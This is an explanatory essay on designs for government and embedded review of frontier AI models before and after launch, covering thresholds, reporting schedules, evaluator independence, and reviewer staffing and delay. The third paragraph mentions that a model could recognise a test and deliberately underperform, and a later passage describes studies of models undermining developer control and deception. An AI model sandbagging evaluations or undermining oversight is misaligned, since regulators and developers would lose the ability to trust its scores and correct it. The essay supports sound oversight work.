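Flex rating suggests a compromise in which most models could launch once their developers file evaluation results, and only a few would wait for a full review. OpenAI's blueprint has part of this idea. It calls for clear thresholds that determine when a new version of a tested model needs another evaluation. Publishing a model's weights would be a sensible second trigger for full review, although the White House framework exempts open models.

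The developer would run a shared set of tests on each new version and compare its results with the last fully reviewed model's. If the gain fell within a preset range and the weights stayed private, the developer could file the results and launch the same day. If the gain were larger, or the developer planned to publish the weights, the launch would be held for perhaps 30 days.

Each new version has to be compared with the last fully reviewed model, or developers could avoid review by making large changes in small steps. Suppose the band is 10 points and the last reviewed model scored 50. A developer then releases versions scoring 58, 66 and 74. Each gains 8 points on the one before, but the second is already 16 points above the reviewed model and should be held for review.

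Even a good threshold depends on scores that reflect the model's abilities. A developer could test a model with weak tools, or the model could recognise the test and deliberately underperform. The reviewer should run some of the tests itself and be able to order a full review when other evidence contradicts the score. The tests also need to be replaced regularly, because a model that already scores 95 out of 100 cannot improve enough to exceed a 10-point band.

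When a review runs past its deadline, the developer should be allowed to launch only if it can reverse the launch. A hosted model could launch because the developer can still withdraw it. A model whose weights will be published should wait for the review to finish. Its developer could offer a hosted version in the meantime, which would give reviewers evidence from real use before the weights become public.

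### Reports on a calendar

Every design so far ties at least some of its duties to a release. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that this is often a mistake. Companies are already in a hurry to launch, so if a report has to be ready first, staff will be under pressure to finish it quickly, even if its quality suffers. The work may also keep safety researchers from doing something more useful.

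Greenblatt also objects that release may come too late to matter. He thinks most of the risk probably comes from models that companies use internally, and someone could steal such a model long before the public sees it. If rules focus on release, companies may start to treat everything before it as safe. The rules also might not cover a model that is never released.

Greenblatt would prefer quarterly reports, or reports due within a set period after a release, such as a month. Companies would also have to report on an unreleased model if it were considerably more capable than their public ones and had been used internally for long enough. He would let companies wait a few months before disclosing such models, partly so that they don't have to reveal future products.

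A report filed on a fixed schedule can arrive after the danger. If a model enters internal use on a random day, the next quarterly report is about 45 days away on average. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview six weeks after it began using an early version widely, so that entire period could have passed without a quarterly report.

Greenblatt concedes that a calendar rule in effect uses an older model's results as evidence about a newer one. He thinks this is acceptable if progress is gradual and companies build in a margin of safety, ideally with safeguards strong enough for any model they might plausibly train in the next six months. If AI began to greatly speed up AI research, that margin would disappear and companies would have to report more often.

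The pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is an example of calendar review. It assessed the risk from misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, so the review did not depend on a launch. But METR published the report on May 19, about nine weeks after the assessment period ended on March 16, and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview between those dates.

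ARI proposes that developers report every quarter on how far they have automated their AI research, including the share of computing power that AI systems use without human direction, and report any major change within four business days. ARI borrows this structure from American securities law, which requires companies to publish quarterly accounts and to disclose important events soon after they happen. The short deadline solves much of the timing problem, as long as developers notice the change and agree that it is major.

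### Reviewers inside the company

A reviewer who works inside the company does not need to wait for a report. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught problems like OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every internal use of a model. Outsiders learn little about these procedures by testing the model alone.

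ARI would give this job to the government, with a permanent team for each developer modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks. Examiners would check whether a company followed its own safety framework and whether that framework met federal standards. Private verifiers could join later, in three phases:

- The government conducts every examination.
- In each area of risk where enough qualified verifiers exist, the developer also hires one from a government-approved list.
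- Two private verifiers examine each such area. The developer chooses one and the government assigns the other.

The government would still do some examinations in every phase, so it could repeat a verifier's work and keep its own expertise. It alone would judge whether a company's framework was adequate.

AI companies have begun to invite outsiders voluntarily. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. But Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

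OpenAI followed in November with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes pilots with agreed limits. Six Apollo staff are spending four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to undermine their developer's control, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower six-week project to check how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception and similar behaviour.

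These terms fall short of what Sam Altman promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) notes that Altman had offered "employee level" access and that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) praises the choice of assessors but agrees that the pilot does not meet the pledge.

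Continuous access adds no delay by itself, and on launch day an embedded reviewer can know far more than an official who has just received a filing. But these reviewers cannot stop a launch, and the government sees most of their work only if they publish it. The company also keeps training new models after a six-week project ends.

### Redaction, independence and capture

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its first report from inside the company, tested how much the public learns from this kind of access. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

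Readers therefore know that something is missing, but they cannot check METR's reasoning, which matters because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. By contrast, METR said it had left out almost nothing important to its conclusions in the four-company pilot earlier in the year. Evaluators with deeper access may learn more but share a smaller portion of it with the public.

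A government could reduce this problem by requiring a confidential, unredacted copy, as the EU's Code largely does. Khan suggests something similar and adds that someone other than the developer should settle disputes over redactions.

Independence is harder to secure. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that the company can withdraw any authority it grants. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges wrote in September, before Anthropic announced that it could not veto METR's reports. That promise answers part of the criticism but does not guarantee that Anthropic will invite METR back after a damaging report.

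The companies have adopted some protections. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess, and OpenAI's rules cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. ARI would go further by having developers pay into a fund that the regulator controls, capping the share of revenue a verifier earns from any one developer, and rotating examination teams. If two examiners reached very different conclusions, the regulator would investigate why.

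Government reviewers can also become too close to the companies. Hardly anyone outside the leading developers has the necessary experience, so Khan expects that CAISI will have to hire from them and that some staff will later return. She recommends recusal rules and cooling-off periods. She also argues that government examiners might be quicker to set up than a new auditing industry, because there are only about five frontier developers. The examiners would at least not depend on a developer's goodwill for access.

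Even an honest and well-informed reviewer can be useless if nobody acts on the findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the new arrangements may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their conclusions carry little weight in the company's decisions. In May 2026 METR (2026) published two versions of its review of an Anthropic risk report, and the second took account of changes that METR expected Anthropic to make to the report. The second version is some evidence that the review had influence, and better evidence of a working review than a statement that METR had read the report.

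### Twenty-four releases under two designs

The choice of review design affects both staffing and delay. Suppose developers release 24 frontier models in a year. Four have large capability gains or published weights, and 20 are smaller updates. In this example, a full review takes five people four weeks, or 20 reviewer-weeks, and a short reading takes two people one week, or two reviewer-weeks.

Under the first design, every release waits for a full review. Under flexible review, only the four large releases wait. The other 20 launch as soon as they are filed and get a short reading, and the agency picks four of them at random for a full review after launch.

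| | Full approval | Flexible review |
|---|---|---|
| Full reviews before launch | 24 × 20 = 480 reviewer-weeks | 4 × 20 = 80 reviewer-weeks |
| Short readings | None | 20 × 2 = 40 reviewer-weeks |
| Random full reviews after launch | None | 4 × 20 = 80 reviewer-weeks |
| **Total work** | **480 reviewer-weeks** | **200 reviewer-weeks** |
| Staff needed, at 44 working weeks each | 11 | 5 |
| **Total delay, with no queue** | **24 × 28 = 672 days** | **4 × 28 = 112 days** |

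If the agency had only five reviewers, full approval would leave about nine reviewer-weeks for each release, less than half the time a full review takes. The agency would have to delay releases or approve them after a much weaker check.

Queues would make the delays longer. Suppose the agency has ten reviewers in two teams, and six developers file on the same day. The teams finish two reviews by day 28, two by day 56 and two by day 84, so the delays total 336 days, compared with 168 if no developer had to wait for a team. If developers could launch after a 28-day deadline, four of the six models would launch before their reviews were finished. A 56-day deadline would reduce that to two.

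Smaller updates may be less dangerous, but delaying them usually costs less too, so flexible review is not automatically better. Suppose a large release has a 1 percent chance of a serious defect and each day of delay costs $10 million. If review has a 50 percent chance of catching the defect, a 28-day hold breaks even when the defect would cause $56 billion of harm. For a smaller update with a tenth of the risk and a tenth of the daily cost, the break-even point is also $56 billion. Lower delay costs alone would then not justify exempting smaller updates. The stronger reason to exempt them is that reviewing them all before launch would take 400 reviewer-weeks that the agency could spend on the most dangerous models.

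The design also depends on sorting releases correctly. If a developer passed off a large change as a small update, there would be a 20 percent chance that the random reviews included it. With three such changes, the chance of reviewing at least one would be about 50 percent. That may be enough to deter developers if the penalty for misreporting is high.

### Signs of a rubber stamp or a bottleneck

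Insurance departments' records show that approval rates reveal little. A body that reviews AI evaluation results could publish more informative measures from its first year without disclosing trade secrets.

| Measure | Warning sign | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Share of filings in which review changed the model, its safeguards or the launch plan | Close to zero for several years | Developers fixed the problems before filing |
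| Share decided by default | Rising, or highest for the most capable models | Several developers filed at once |
| Share of decisions in the last few days before a deadline | High, with few questions earlier in the review | Reviewers used the full time for difficult cases |
| Serious flaws that random reviews find after launch | Common in models that had passed | New methods of attack appeared after launch |
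| Share of serious warnings on which developers acted | Low | The warnings were weak or mistaken |
| Days that a finished model waited only for the reviewer | Rising, especially for the slowest tenth of cases | The developer's filing was incomplete |
| Reviewer-weeks per full review | Falling as models become more complex | Better tools made the work faster |

The first five rows mainly help detect rubber-stamping. Waiting time is the best sign of a bottleneck, but the total wait can exaggerate how much the review delayed a launch. If a developer files on day 0, takes 10 days to answer questions and finishes its own launch preparations on day 25, a decision on day 30 delays the launch by only five days. The agency should therefore record all of these dates.

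When an agency receives few filings, the other measures take time to become informative. Suppose a careful review would lead to an important change in 10 percent of filings. An agency that receives 24 filings a year would still have an 8 percent chance of seeing no such changes in a given year. The chance of seeing none in two years would be below 1 percent, so an agency with that record would need to explain why its reviews seemed to change nothing.

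An agency could also test its reviewers by giving them models or filings with planted flaws. This would estimate the chance that a review catches a serious defect, which is necessary for applying the break-even rule and can't be calculated from ordinary records. But if reviewers caught five out of ten flaws, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19 to 81 percent, so the agency would have to repeat the test over several years. It would also have to use flaws that resemble those developers actually miss.
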